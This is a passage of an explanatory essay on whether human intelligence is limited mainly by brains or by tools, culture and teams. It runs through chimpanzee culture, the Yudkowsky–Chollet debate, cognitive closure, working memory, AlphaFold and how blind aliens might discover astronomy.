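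Ten societies are a small sample, though, and Hawaii had more than 15 times as many people as the next largest. There are also clear exceptions. The Trobriand Islands had 8,000 people and 19 kinds of tool, while Yap had fewer than 5,000 people and 43 kinds. Laboratory studies offer some independent support. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that improvements are more likely to accumulate in larger groups and in only partly connected groups.

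In 2016, the philosopher Krist Vaesen and three archaeologists rejected the whole approach. Henrich's model needs learners to seek out the best expert, they objected, but children in many small societies learn mainly from their parents. If everyone copies a parent, the most skilled person has no more pupils than anyone else, and population size stops mattering. They also pointed out that several studies of hunter-gatherers found no link between population and the complexity of toolkits, and that climate and the risk of going hungry were better predictors. Tasmanians may have given up fishing because seals and shellfish gave them more food for less effort.

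These objections make Tasmania a doubtful example of lost skill. Even if Henrich is right, brains still matter in his model, because how far a learner falls short of the expert depends partly on the learner's memory, attention and understanding. In the table's example, the harder skill needs a population of about 4,550 to survive. If better brains cut α from 9β to 7β, about 620 people would be enough, roughly a seventh as many.

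### Why don't chimpanzees build up a culture?

Yudkowsky replies to Chollet mainly by applying each of Chollet's arguments to chimpanzees. For example, a chimpanzee's brain, like a human's, is one part of a larger system that includes its body, its group and its surroundings. If being part of such a system kept a better brain from achieving much more, humans couldn't be much more capable than chimpanzees, but we are.

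Chimpanzees have tools and traditions. In West Africa they crack nuts with stones, and young ones take years to learn how. Archaeologists have found that chimpanzees in Ivory Coast used stones about 4,300 years ago in much the same way as they do today; over the same period, people went from bronze axes to spacecraft.

Chimpanzees don't catch up with humans even when people give them human tools and company. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son, and they continued for nine months. At first she obeyed more spoken requests than he did, but she never learned to talk. Apes lack the vocal control for speech, so later researchers tried sign language. By her trainers' count, a chimpanzee named Washoe learned about 130 signs, and her adopted son picked up dozens from her and other chimpanzees. But chimpanzees have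 never turned such signs into a language that grows from one generation to the next.

Chollet, on the other side, points out that children who grow up without human company don't acquire normal language or thought, which suggests that a human brain achieves little without culture. There are few such cases, and some of the children may have had disabilities or suffered severe neglect. But together with the evidence that chimpanzees achieve little even with human culture, these cases suggest that brains and culture are complements.

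Yudkowsky adds that our need for culture doesn't show how much of our intelligence is stored in it. Vision also fails to develop normally in children who see nothing in their early years, but that doesn't mean the ability to see is stored in what children look at. Since children almost always grow up around other people, the brain could evolve to depend on their company. If children had often grown up alone, the brain might have evolved another way to develop.

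A difference in brains therefore had to come before tools and culture could build up as they did. This counts strongly against the claim that brains don't matter, but it is compatible with Vinding's claim that they are one bottleneck among many.

### Was the difference one of degree or a threshold?

Human and chimpanzee brains are built in similar ways. Ours is about three times as large, and the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has found that it has roughly as many nerve cells as we would expect in a primate brain of its size. This looks like a difference of degree, yet only humans have built power stations, which looks like a difference in kind.

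A simple model shows how a small difference in ability could produce both. Suppose each generation keeps a share *r* of the techniques it inherits, invents *c* new ones from scratch, and makes further ones by combining those it already has, in proportion *b*. The number of techniques then follows

$$K_{t+1} = (r+b)\,K_t + c.$$

The culture levels off at *c*/(1 − *r* − *b*) techniques if *r* + *b* is below 1, and keeps gaining techniques if the sum is above 1. The table assumes that the culture starts with no techniques and that *c* is 1.

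| Value of *r* + *b* | Techniques after 10 generations | Techniques after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 2.1 million |
| 1.03 | 11.5 | 230 trillion |

The first two species are almost equally good at keeping and combining techniques, and after ten generations nobody would notice the difference. After a thousand generations, one has 21,000 times as many techniques as the other. The large gap in achievements between humans and chimpanzees is therefore poor evidence of an equally large gap between individual minds.

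Some recent evidence suggests that chimpanzees aren't far below such a threshold. In 2024, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues left a puzzle box with two groups of chimpanzees for three months, and none solved it. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each group, 14 others learned the solution. Chimpanzees can therefore learn a skill they failed to invent, which is one requirement of cumulative culture.

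The early history of our species also fits the threshold explanation. The first known *Homo sapiens* lived about 300,000 years ago, and people began farming about 12,000 years ago, so humans lived only as hunter-gatherers for about 96% of that time. If large modern brains alone had been enough to transform the world, they should have done so sooner. But the climate was less stable before farming began, and the brain's shape was still changing for much of that period.

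The two explanations lead to different predictions about minds more intelligent than ours. Suppose the human advantage comes mainly from what each individual can work out. Then a mind as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, given today's laboratories and libraries, should almost at once start solving problems that no one else has been able to solve.

If the advantage came mainly from crossing the threshold, a better mind can't cross it again in the same way, because our culture already grows. Its advantage would be faster growth, as in the last row of the table. That advantage would start small but could become enormous, though something else would limit a real culture before it reached 230 trillion techniques. People might keep up for a time by copying the better mind's discoveries, as chimpanzees copied the trained one.

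The length of the slow start depends on the length of a generation. A human generation is about 25 years, so 1,000 generations take about 25,000 years. Yudkowsky points out that every newborn human must learn everything from scratch, whereas a machine can copy what another has learned. Copying would bring *r* close to 1 and shorten a generation to the time it takes to copy a file. So even if the threshold explanation is right, machines might not need thousands of years to move ahead.

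### The comparison that history can't provide

Yudkowsky compares a human facing a superintelligence to someone in 1517 who sees the plans for an air conditioner. That person wouldn't recognise the machine as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between humans and chimpanzees is similar but much larger.

His example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because people in 1517 had the same brains as we do. Five centuries of accumulated knowledge were enough to produce something that would have looked like magic to them. But teaching may not make up for a difference in brains as it does for a difference in knowledge. A bright person from 1517 could learn how an air conditioner works in a few lessons, and no chimpanzee ever could.

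Chollet argues that civilisation has long been improving itself but has made only steady progress. He estimates that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has grown exponentially, and at 3% a year it doubles about every 23 years. He broadly accepts that science itself has not been speeding up, but he blames badly run institutions and brains that can't hold all that scientists now know. If he is right about brains, progress has been slow partly because of a limit that Chollet says we don't have.

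Chollet also wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but ran their experiments on ordinary computers. He guesses that progress would be perhaps 50 times as fast, and not 1,000, because the researchers would still have to wait for results. Chollet's claim would be right only if faster thinking barely sped up progress at all.

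No historical case can settle this question. We know from the last 20,000 years what happens when tools improve and brains stay the same, and we know from chimpanzees what happens when a lesser brain gets better tools. We have no example of a better brain working with the tools we already have. Chess and Go programs come closest, but those games require no laboratories and very few tools.

Tools and culture explain nearly all the growth in human power since modern brains appeared, because brains have changed too little since then to explain it. A forecaster who expects AI to remain a tool that people use can reasonably expect this pattern to continue. The pattern is a much poorer guide to a machine that invents its own tools, because minds no better than ours invented every tool so far.

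## Can tools and teams make up for the limits of a single mind?

Several philosophers think that some knowledge will stay out of our reach whatever tools we invent. Colin McGinn called this cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is closed to a property or theory if the mind can't form the concepts needed to understand it. A monkey, for example, presumably can't form the concept of an electron.

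McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it could never understand the answer physicists have found, because it couldn't think about atoms. He believes people are in the same position with consciousness. Something about the brain must explain how it produces experiences, and the explanation needn't be supernatural. But we can't find it by looking inward, where we observe only our experiences, or by examining the brain, where we observe only cells and chemicals. McGinn later suggested that this is because we understand things by finding their parts and the laws by which the parts combine, and consciousness doesn't seem to be made of parts in this way.

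The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can solve in principle, from mysteries, which they can't. Heredity was a problem in this sense, since the discovery of DNA explained it. Chomsky thinks children are born ready to learn only certain kinds of grammar, and he suspects that an inborn "science-forming faculty" likewise limits which theories adults can reach. He doesn't claim to know which questions are mysteries.

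The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that every possible mind, even a superintelligence, would be unable to think some thoughts. Vlerick (2014) recounts his reasoning in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*. Fodor held that a mind needs some built-in structure, because things without any, such as bricks, don't learn, and he couldn't see how any structure could avoid ruling out some beliefs.

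In one sense Fodor is right. A finite brain can be in only finitely many states, so some thoughts are too long for it. Even a mind with endless memory couldn't name every number, because there are more decimals than finite sentences, as the mathematician Georg Cantor proved. But these limits apply to all minds, so they give no reason to think that humans in particular are cut off from an important part of nature.

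### Does a limited mind have to miss part of the world?

Vlerick accepts that biology limits which thoughts people can have, but denies that it must therefore limit what they can think about, because two quite different thoughts can be about the same thing.

Two creatures that can't think each other's thoughts can still find the same mark on a ruler. Suppose one gives positions on a one-metre ruler as decimals, and the other can only say which half of a stretch something is in. The first puts a mark at 0.7 metres. The second says "right, left, right, right", which narrows the position to between 0.6875 and 0.75 metres. After ten more halvings, it has located the mark to within a tenth of a millimetre.

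The example shows that limits on what a creature can think don't necessarily limit what it can know about the world, but it doesn't prove that people can understand everything. A third creature that could count only in whole metres would never locate the mark. Vlerick agrees that closure remains possible.

Vlerick also objects that McGinn judges people by their unaided brains. McGinn listed flying among the things that humans shouldn't attempt, and Vlerick points out that we fly in aeroplanes. McGinn could reply that explaining consciousness requires a new kind of concept, which no amount of computing power would supply. Vlerick answers that tools can change our concepts as well as speed up our reasoning. The philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in the eighteenth century that people could conceive of space and time only as absolute. Mathematics that Kant didn't have helped Einstein conceive of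 them differently.

### Can people have a theory that they don't grasp?

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) argue in *The end of science?* that the pessimists confuse two kinds of understanding. Representational access means being able to form an accurate theory of something. Imaginative understanding means grasping that theory intuitively, as most people grasp why a ball rolls downhill.

Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. People can work out its properties even though nobody can picture one. Dragging a square at right angles to its surface sweeps out a cube, and dragging a cube in a fourth direction sweeps out a tesseract. The tesseract has 16 corners, 8 from the cube's starting position and 8 from its final position. Its 32 edges are the 12 from each position plus the 8 traced by the moving corners. The same method gives 24 square faces. Pythagoras's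 theorem still works, so a tesseract with one-metre edges measures √4 = 2 metres between opposite corners.

Quantum mechanics is harder to grasp, and there too the theory works far better than the imagination. Suppose a device sends particles of light (photons) one at a time towards a half-silvered mirror, from which each can take either of two routes. A second half-silvered mirror brings the routes together and leads to two detectors, A and B. Physicists give each route to each detector an amplitude, which is like a probability except that it can be negative. (In general it is a complex number.) They add the amplitudes and square the total to get the probability. With the routes set to equal lengths, the probabilities for A and B are

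$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = 0.$$

Every photon reaches A. If someone blocks one route, only one amplitude is left for each detector, so a photon has a (1/2)² = 1/4 chance of reaching each one. Blocking a route therefore makes photons arrive at B, where none arrived before. Experiments confirm this, and the best predictions of quantum theory match measurements to about one part in a trillion. Yet the physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands quantum theory.

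McGinn's main evidence for closure is the deep confusion people feel when they think about the mind and the brain. Boudry and colleagues point out that quantum mechanics causes the same confusion, yet physicists developed an accurate theory. Confusion is therefore weak evidence that a theory is out of reach.

Intuition can also improve with practice. A beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics, while an expert often senses that an answer is wrong before checking it. Physicists develop this intuition partly by comparing new ideas with things they already understand, such as water waves, and each comparison can become the basis for another. Newton explained a planet's orbit by comparing it to a cannonball fired from a very high mountain. Two centuries later, Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to a solar system. That comparison was wrong in important ways, but it helped physicists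 reach a better one.

Boudry and colleagues therefore expect science to slow down gradually rather than stop suddenly. They imagine that alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago might have wrongly concluded that humans could never understand curved space, because humans had only ever dealt with slow, medium-sized objects. Humans have since come to understand it, although their biology has hardly changed.

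This is a good reason not to declare a question hopeless, but the example comes from a biased sample, because a list of things that people once couldn't understand and now can will never include anything we can never understand. Consciousness is still hard to explain. In 1998, the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet Chalmers that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years, and he conceded in 2023.

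Closer To Truth's *McGinn's ultimate mystery mysterianism* quotes McGinn's later claim that human intelligence "will never unravel" the bond between mind and brain. Boudry and colleagues reply that to know this, someone would have to show that no possible combination of tools, including ones not yet invented, would help. They are right that McGinn can't show this, but they can't show that some combination would help either, and they accept that parts of reality may stay beyond us.

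### Could people understand anything that can be explained?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes the much stronger claim that no part of reality is beyond human understanding. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that some parts may be, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's brain. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, Deutsch replies that this "cannot be so". If our brains lack only speed or memory, he argues, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something that no machine could supply, then Rees's suggestion amounts to claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the supernatural.

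His point about speed and memory rests on computational universality. In 1936, Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any step-by-step procedure if it has the right instructions and enough time and storage. The machine only reads and writes symbols and moves along a strip of paper, so a person with a pencil can do everything it does. A person with unlimited time and paper could therefore follow instructions to solve any problem that a computer can solve. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* discusses an essay in which Deutsch says he extended the idea to physical objects in the 1980s. If he is right, a computer, or a person with enough paper, could simulate an alien's brain.

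This argument has the same weakness as DragonGod's claim that people can learn anything computable, because nobody has unlimited time. A person working at one step a second would need about 1,900 years to do what a computer running at a billion steps a second does in one minute.

Following instructions also doesn't amount to understanding. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but uses a rule book to write perfect replies to Chinese messages. The man doesn't understand the conversation. Some philosophers say that the man and the book together do, but that wouldn't do much to support Deutsch's view, because the man himself still wouldn't understand it. A reader of the discussion about universal explainers gives the example of a small child, who could learn to manipulate the symbols of an advanced theory without any idea of what they were for. If the child forgot a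 rule, they couldn't work it out again.

Another limit of universality is that it guarantees only that a person could run the right program if somebody supplied it, not that anyone could find it.

Deutsch thinks the ability to explain everything depends on the mind's "software" as well as on universality, and that humans acquired this software in a single jump. His case for this depends on the argument about the supernatural, which is weaker than his argument about hardware. A theory could be natural and still need concepts that our minds can't form, as McGinn proposed.

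Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* sides with Rees, arguing that natural selection designed us for reproducing, "not for understanding black holes or protein-folding". But selection didn't design us for algebra either, and we can do it, so we can't infer our limits from what our ancestors needed.

In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Patel raised a more practical objection. In an American survey, 21–24% of adults had such poor literacy that many couldn't add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether these people could have invented quantum computing, if every healthy person can explain anything. Deutsch answered that they could have learned to, but that their culture and interests had led them elsewhere. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to study. Many of the adults in that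 survey were immigrants still learning English, which fits his answer. Patel replied that identical twins who grow up apart still have very similar IQs. Deutsch suggested that some unnoticed feature of the twins might lead different parents to treat them alike.

Deutsch's view is hard to test, because he can explain almost any failure to learn as a lack of interest. The view would gain support if good teaching regularly turned adults who struggled with arithmetic into physicists.

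### Does a notebook enlarge working memory?

Chollet makes a more modest claim than Deutsch, and one that is easier to test. In a March 2026 post quoted by Noahpinion, he wrote that machines' advantages in speed, memory and recall are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools".

Tools can make up for some mental limits better than others. A computer can carry out steps enormously fast, but only if its user can specify them. Search engines provide almost perfect recall to people who know what to look for. A chemist who has forgotten that a reaction exists won't think to search for it, whereas it might occur to a chemist who remembers it.

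Working memory is the hardest advantage to get from tools or teams. It holds the few things a person can keep in mind and use at once. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) cites the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate of its capacity, "the magical number 7, plus or minus 2". Later researchers have put the number nearer four.

The number of things people can relate to one another seems just as small, even with the information in front of them. In 2005, the psychologist Graeme Halford and three colleagues gave experienced researchers and graduate students charts showing how several factors interact. For example, people's preference for fresh cakes over frozen ones might depend on the flavour, and the effect of flavour might in turn depend on the icing. The participants became slower and less accurate when they went from three factors to four,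 and with five they did no better than guessing.

Towell bases his objection to Chollet on this kind of limit. Towell argues that you can write 500 variables in a notebook, but you still have to think about them roughly seven at a time, so you can't see a pattern that involves all 500 at once. There are also too many combinations to try. Five hundred variables form about 1.5 quadrillion groups of seven, and examining one group every second would take 47 million years.

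But a person with a pencil can find some patterns that involve hundreds of variables. Suppose a lamp is connected to some of 500 switches and lights up when an odd number of those connected switches are on. If at least eight are connected and all the switches are set at random, you can't learn anything about the lamp from any group of seven. Yet someone who suspected this kind of rule could record a little over 500 settings and find the connected switches with school algebra, eliminating one unknown at a time. This would take up to about 125 million simple steps, or four years at one step a second. A computer would finish in well under a second, and the person could then state the rule in a sentence.

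Suspecting the rule in the first place is the hard part, and the limit on working memory may matter a great deal there. People partly escape that limit by chunking, or treating several things as one. In 1973, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to players for five seconds. A master could put about 16 pieces back in the right places and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master lost this advantage because there were no familiar groups to recognise. Scientific concepts work in a similar way. "Temperature" sums up the motion of trillions of molecules in a single number, so an engineer can think about temperature without picturing the molecules.

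### Is protein folding beyond human working memory?

Towell's main example is AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds of them, and each affects how the others fold. Towell argues that the problem can't be solved by dividing it into small pieces, and that AlphaFold succeeded because it processes all the interactions at once.

The design of AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough in 2020, doesn't fit this description well. The program compares a protein with related proteins from other species. Biologists had worked out by the 1990s that when two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably neighbours. AlphaFold keeps a record for every pair of amino acids and repeatedly adjusts these records using groups of three, since if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far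 from C.

Much of AlphaFold's work consists of relating two or three amino acids at a time, which people can do, but it does this far more often than people could. A protein of 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. After many rounds, each record AlphaFold keeps reflects information from the whole protein. A prediction takes trillions of arithmetic steps. At one step a second, a person would need about 32,000 years to complete a single trillion.

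AlphaFold therefore supports a weaker version of Towell's objection. No person could do this work with a notebook, and no biologist can hold the finished calculation in mind. But the problem did divide into small pieces, and people found many of them. The program also needed fast chips and about 170,000 known protein structures, so human brains weren't the only obstacle.

Whether AlphaFold counts for or against Chollet depends on what he means by a tool. Any biologist can now use AlphaFold, so Chollet could call it one of the external tools he meant. But if every machine that people can operate counts as a tool, his claim that people can gain nearly all of a machine's advantages is true by definition and not very informative. Smith takes Chollet to mean groups of people with pre-AI computing tools, and AlphaFold is a clear counterexample to that version of the claim.

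### How fast can ideas pass between people?

A team has more working memory than any of its members. Boudry and colleagues suggest that no single scientist understands every detail of how physicists found the Higgs boson, although the scientific community as a whole does. But team members have to explain things to one another, which is slow.

*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that human languages convey about 39 bits of information a second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities. The 17 languages studied carry between 5 and 8 bits per syllable, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*. At 5 bits, a speaker needs nearly eight syllables a second to reach 39 bits, and at 8 bits, slightly fewer than five. Speakers of languages with simpler syllables talk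 faster, which roughly makes up for the lower information per syllable.

An hour of speech at this rate comes to about 18 kilobytes, which an ordinary broadband connection can carry in a few thousandths of a second. Much of that information is detail about sounds. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites an estimate by Bergey and DeDeo that the rate is only about 13 bits a second when measured by words.

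These figures measure how hard it is to guess the next syllable or word, not how much the listener learns. A doctor who says "appendicitis" to a surgeon conveys in one second what might take several minutes to explain to someone without medical training. Shared training lets people convey more with each bit, so the bottleneck is tightest between people from different fields.

A faster way to communicate might not help much. *Professional or Amateur?* reports that sign languages seem to convey meaning about as quickly as spoken ones, which suggests that the tongue isn't what limits speech. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, while people's behaviour expresses only about 10, whether they are typing, playing a game or recalling a list. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) concludes that if people form their thoughts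 at about 10 bits a second, someone typing through a brain implant may be no faster than someone making a phone call.

Other researchers object that the figure covers only deliberate thought and leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the nervous system (*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, 2026). But deliberate thought is the part that matters for explaining a theory to a colleague. All the estimates come from people using their natural bodies, so nobody yet knows what a very good implant would do.

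Larger teams make the problem worse. In a team of *n* people, the number of pairs who might need to talk is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

The software engineer Fred Brooks used this formula in 1975 to explain why adding programmers to a late project can make it later. The table shows what happens if every pair talks for ten minutes a week.

| Team size | Number of pairs | Hours each person spends talking per week |
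|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 45 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 16.5 |
| 241 | 28,920 | 40 |

A team of 241 would have no time left for anything else. Real organisations avoid this by having people report to a leader, which needs only 240 links. But a leader who hears ten half-hour reports and then gives one has to leave out about nine-tenths of the detail, and after two such levels about 99% is gone. This is harmless if the lost details were unimportant, but if two of them would have solved a problem together, the organisation may miss the answer even though its members had all the information they needed.

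By the 1980s, medical researchers had published evidence that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. Other researchers had found that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes the fingers go cold and numb, have unusually thick blood. The two groups hardly ever cited each other. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson read both sets of papers and suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. The medical community already had both findings, but the idea of connecting them first appeared when one person had read about both.

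### Why do researchers work in larger teams?

Nobody can read everything that might matter. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* estimates that someone who finished two books a week from age 8 to 78 would read 7,280. The PubMed database adds over a million papers on medicine and biology every year.

As knowledge accumulates, each generation has to learn more before it can add anything. Benjamin Jones, the economist who modelled bottlenecks in research, calls this the "burden of knowledge". Researchers can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, and specialists then need colleagues who know the rest. Jones and two co-authors found that the average scientific paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. He also found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors were about six years older when they made their discoveries at the end of the twentieth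 century than at the beginning.

Jones found that American inventors work in larger teams and specialise more in fields where new inventions build on a longer chain of earlier ones, as the burden of knowledge predicts. Team sizes could also have grown for other reasons, such as cheap travel, email, or a habit of naming more people as authors, but email doesn't predict this difference between fields.

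If he is right, someone who could learn three specialties in the time others take to learn one could do the work of a three-person team without having to coordinate with anyone. A machine that had read every paper might find connections like Swanson's even if it had no talent for original thought.

### What if nobody can put the knowledge into words?

Some know-how is never shared in conversation. Smith's example in *Noahpinion* is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print computer chips. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith thinks the skill consists of countless small tricks, spread among many employees who aren't always aware of using them. He infers this because China hasn't managed to steal it, but Zeiss's equipment and suppliers may also be hard to copy.

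The sociologist Harry Collins provided firmer evidence in the 1970s, when he studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded using only the published papers. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built the laser.

Smith suggests that AI could gather such know-how by recording workers through smart glasses and sensors, though he concedes in a reply to a reader that this is speculative. A camera would miss what a worker feels through the fingertips, but a glove with sensors might capture it. The AI could also try small changes and see which improved the product.

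Smith also suggests, more boldly, that nature may contain regularities too diffuse for anyone to put into words, which he calls "cloud laws". Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules that would explain how people convey meaning, and made little progress. Then language models learned to write fluently, though no one can state what they learned as a short set of rules. Smith wonders whether economies, plasmas and turbulent air also follow patterns somewhere between a neat formula and chaos. He argues that a team of people couldn't find such patterns because each member would have to reduce what they noticed to a simple explanation before passing it on.

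One person could not explain a cloud law to another by reciting it. AlphaFold 2, for example, has about 93 million adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, someone speaking at 39 bits a second would take about 14 months to recite them without a break, and the listener would understand no more than before. A computer can copy the same numbers in seconds, so people can easily share a cloud law without understanding it.

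But a pattern may look like a cloud only because nobody has found the simple law behind it. Astronomers used dozens of circles to predict the planets' movements until Johannes Kepler replaced them with one ellipse for each planet. Language may also turn out to be simpler than it looks. The success of language models shows that a huge collection of numbers can capture its patterns, but it doesn't rule out a short description. Researchers could look for evidence of simpler patterns by shrinking neural networks. If a network a thousandth of the size predicted a turbulent flow just as well, the pattern would be simpler than it seemed, and people might eventually be able to describe it.

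### When does a tool replace understanding instead of extending it?

Someone who multiplies 48 by 21 on a calculator usually still understands the answer. They know what multiplication is, so they can explain the result and say roughly how it would change if the numbers did. They can also see that it should be about 1,000, so they notice if a slip of the finger produces 10,080.

Vlerick describes a colour-blind man who learns which objects are red by asking his wife. This gives him access to a property he can't see, just as litmus paper gives a chemist access to acidity. But he can't tell when his wife is wrong. The chemist is better off if she knows some chemistry, because she can check the litmus paper against other reactions. The wife and the litmus paper both extend what a person can detect, but how much they extend that person's understanding depends on what else the person knows.

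Many cases fall in between. In 1976, two mathematicians proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to more than a thousand special cases and had a computer check them. Mathematicians understand why those cases settle the question, and can examine any one of them, but nobody has gone through them all by hand. Some mathematicians complained that they learned from the proof that the theorem was true, but not why.

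Towell worries about what happens when people can't follow a machine's reasoning at all. They could build a second machine to check the first, but then they would have to trust the second. He argues that this chain of checks has to end in something a person understands.

In mathematics, tools can make up for the limits of a single mind. In 2005, the computer scientist Georges Gonthier had a program verify the proof of the four-colour theorem. The program's core, which decides whether each step is valid, is small enough for a person to read and understand. Someone who trusts the core can trust a proof far too long to follow. Biologists can similarly check AlphaFold's prediction of a protein's shape by determining the shape in the laboratory. A plan that can be tried only once, such as a new constitution, has no equivalent check. If a machine proposed such a plan, someone who couldn't follow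 the reasoning behind it would have to rely on how well the machine's earlier advice had turned out.

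## Would minds with different senses or bodies share our concepts?

People who use notebooks and computers still start from human concepts. An animal or an alien might start from quite different ones, because its senses and needs differ from ours. Some philosophers think such a mind would describe a world we could hardly recognise. Others argue that anything able to solve hard problems would arrive at many of our ideas.

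The biologist Jakob von Uexküll gave the classic description of these differences in 1934. He thought each animal lives in its own perceived world, its *Umwelt*, which contains only what the animal can detect and act on. A tick waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid, which mammals give off through their skin, and then it drops. If it lands on something warm, it looks for a patch without much hair and bites. The mammal's colour and shape are not part of the tick's world.

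Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that bees can see and humans can't. But botanists found the markings with cameras, so a species that builds instruments can learn about things its senses can't detect.

Bats find their way by calling and listening for echoes. Scientists can use instruments to record the calls and trace the signals through a bat's brain, but the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that this would never tell them what the experience is like for the bat. He thought that someone who imagines hanging upside down in an attic learns only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat.

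Nagel's argument concerns experience, but species can share a lot of knowledge without sharing experiences. A person who sees a moth one metre away and a bat that hears its call echo off the moth after six milliseconds have both located the same moth. Nagel wrote that a Martian who knew nothing of vision could understand lightning as a physical event, though not what lightning is to us. So a difference in senses may prevent one species from imagining another's experience while still allowing both to represent the same things.

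Ludwig Wittgenstein's best-known remark on the subject sounds more pessimistic: "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." He thought words get their meaning from the activities in which people use them. "Promise", for example, makes sense among people who make plans together and blame one another for breaking them, which lions don't do. But lions hunt, feed their young and avoid fire, so we could probably understand a talking lion who told us where the zebras were. Its remarks would be harder to follow the less they concerned activities we share.

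Dunér (2014), in *Interstellar Intersubjectivity*, expects something similar with aliens. He thinks the most we can hope to share with them is attention to the same object. To understand their feelings and intentions, we would need to know more about their history.

### Would they build a different science?

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1985 that aliens would probably not have our science. He rejected the common assumption that there can be only one correct science because there is only one world, arguing that a science also depends on who is asking the questions. Beings with other senses and needs would notice different things and sort them into different categories. They might not even use numbers as we do. An intelligent species in a dark ocean, for example, might have an excellent theory of currents long before it wondered how solid objects fall.

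But two sciences can differ without contradicting each other. A road map and a geological map of the same country have little in common, yet both can be accurate, and a traveller can learn to use both. The theory of water currents and the theory of falling bodies both follow from Newton's laws, so two species that started with different theories might eventually arrive at the same laws if they kept extending their sciences.

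Two species with different senses or bodies might not recognise at first that their theories agree. Newton calculated a ball's path from the forces on it at each moment. In the eighteenth century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange used a method that assigns a number to each path the ball might take and uses those numbers to find the real one. The two methods use very different concepts, but physicists have proved that they give the same predictions. The two species might need a similar proof when they compare their theories.

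### How would a sightless civilisation find the stars?

Sheri Wells-Jensen, a linguist who is blind, worked out one such history in detail. Futurism gives the title of her paper as "Alternative Perceptual Systems and Discovery of Basic Astronomical Phenomena". She presented the work in 2016 at a workshop in Puerto Rico on the minds of extraterrestrials. Her imaginary species, the Krikkits, has human intelligence and lives on an Earth-like planet with a large moon, but cannot see.

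According to Universe Today's *Alien Minds Part III*, the Krikkits could identify plants by touch and mark their crops with stakes and piles of rock. They could find their way with canes, echoes and a magnetic compass, and do arithmetic on something like an abacus. Fire would let them bake pots and smelt metal, and experiments with metals and magnets would lead them to electricity and radio. Until then, the only object they would know of in the sky would be the sun, because they could feel its heat.

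| Discovery | Humans | Krikkits |
|---|---|---|
| Farming and metalworking | Prehistory | Early |
| The moon | Prehistory | After inventing radar |
| The planet is round | Ancient Greece | After inventing radar |
| Electricity | Mainly the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries | Before they know of the moon |
| Visible light | Always familiar | Late, as one more invisible radiation like X-rays |
| The stars | Prehistory | After building instruments that detect light |

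A sightless civilization could detect its moon by radar, since an echo from ours returns in about 2.6 seconds. Dupont's *BGSU scholar Sheri Wells-Jensen imagines a sightless civilization* also describes radar revealing the stars, which is much less plausible. An echo from even the nearest star beyond the sun would take more than eight years and would be far too weak to detect. A radio receiver would work better. In the early 1930s, the engineer Karl Jansky picked up radio waves from the Milky Way while looking for the source of static on telephone links.

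Long before they had radar, the Krikkits might also suspect that they had a moon. On Earth, high tides arrive about 50 minutes later each day and are especially high about every 15 days. Krikkits on a similar coast could compare the tides with the sun's daily warmth. A good mathematician among them might infer that a second, unseen body was pulling on the sea.

Wells-Jensen tested parts of the story herself. In her yard, she tried to trace the shadows cast by the sun, and she learned to blow glass because her family wouldn't let her build a smelter. These tests, and the achievements of blind naturalists and mathematicians, show that many skills don't require sight. They are weaker evidence about what an entirely blind civilisation could do, because blind people today can use seeds, tools and books that sighted people produced, while the Krikkits would have to invent everything without that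 help.

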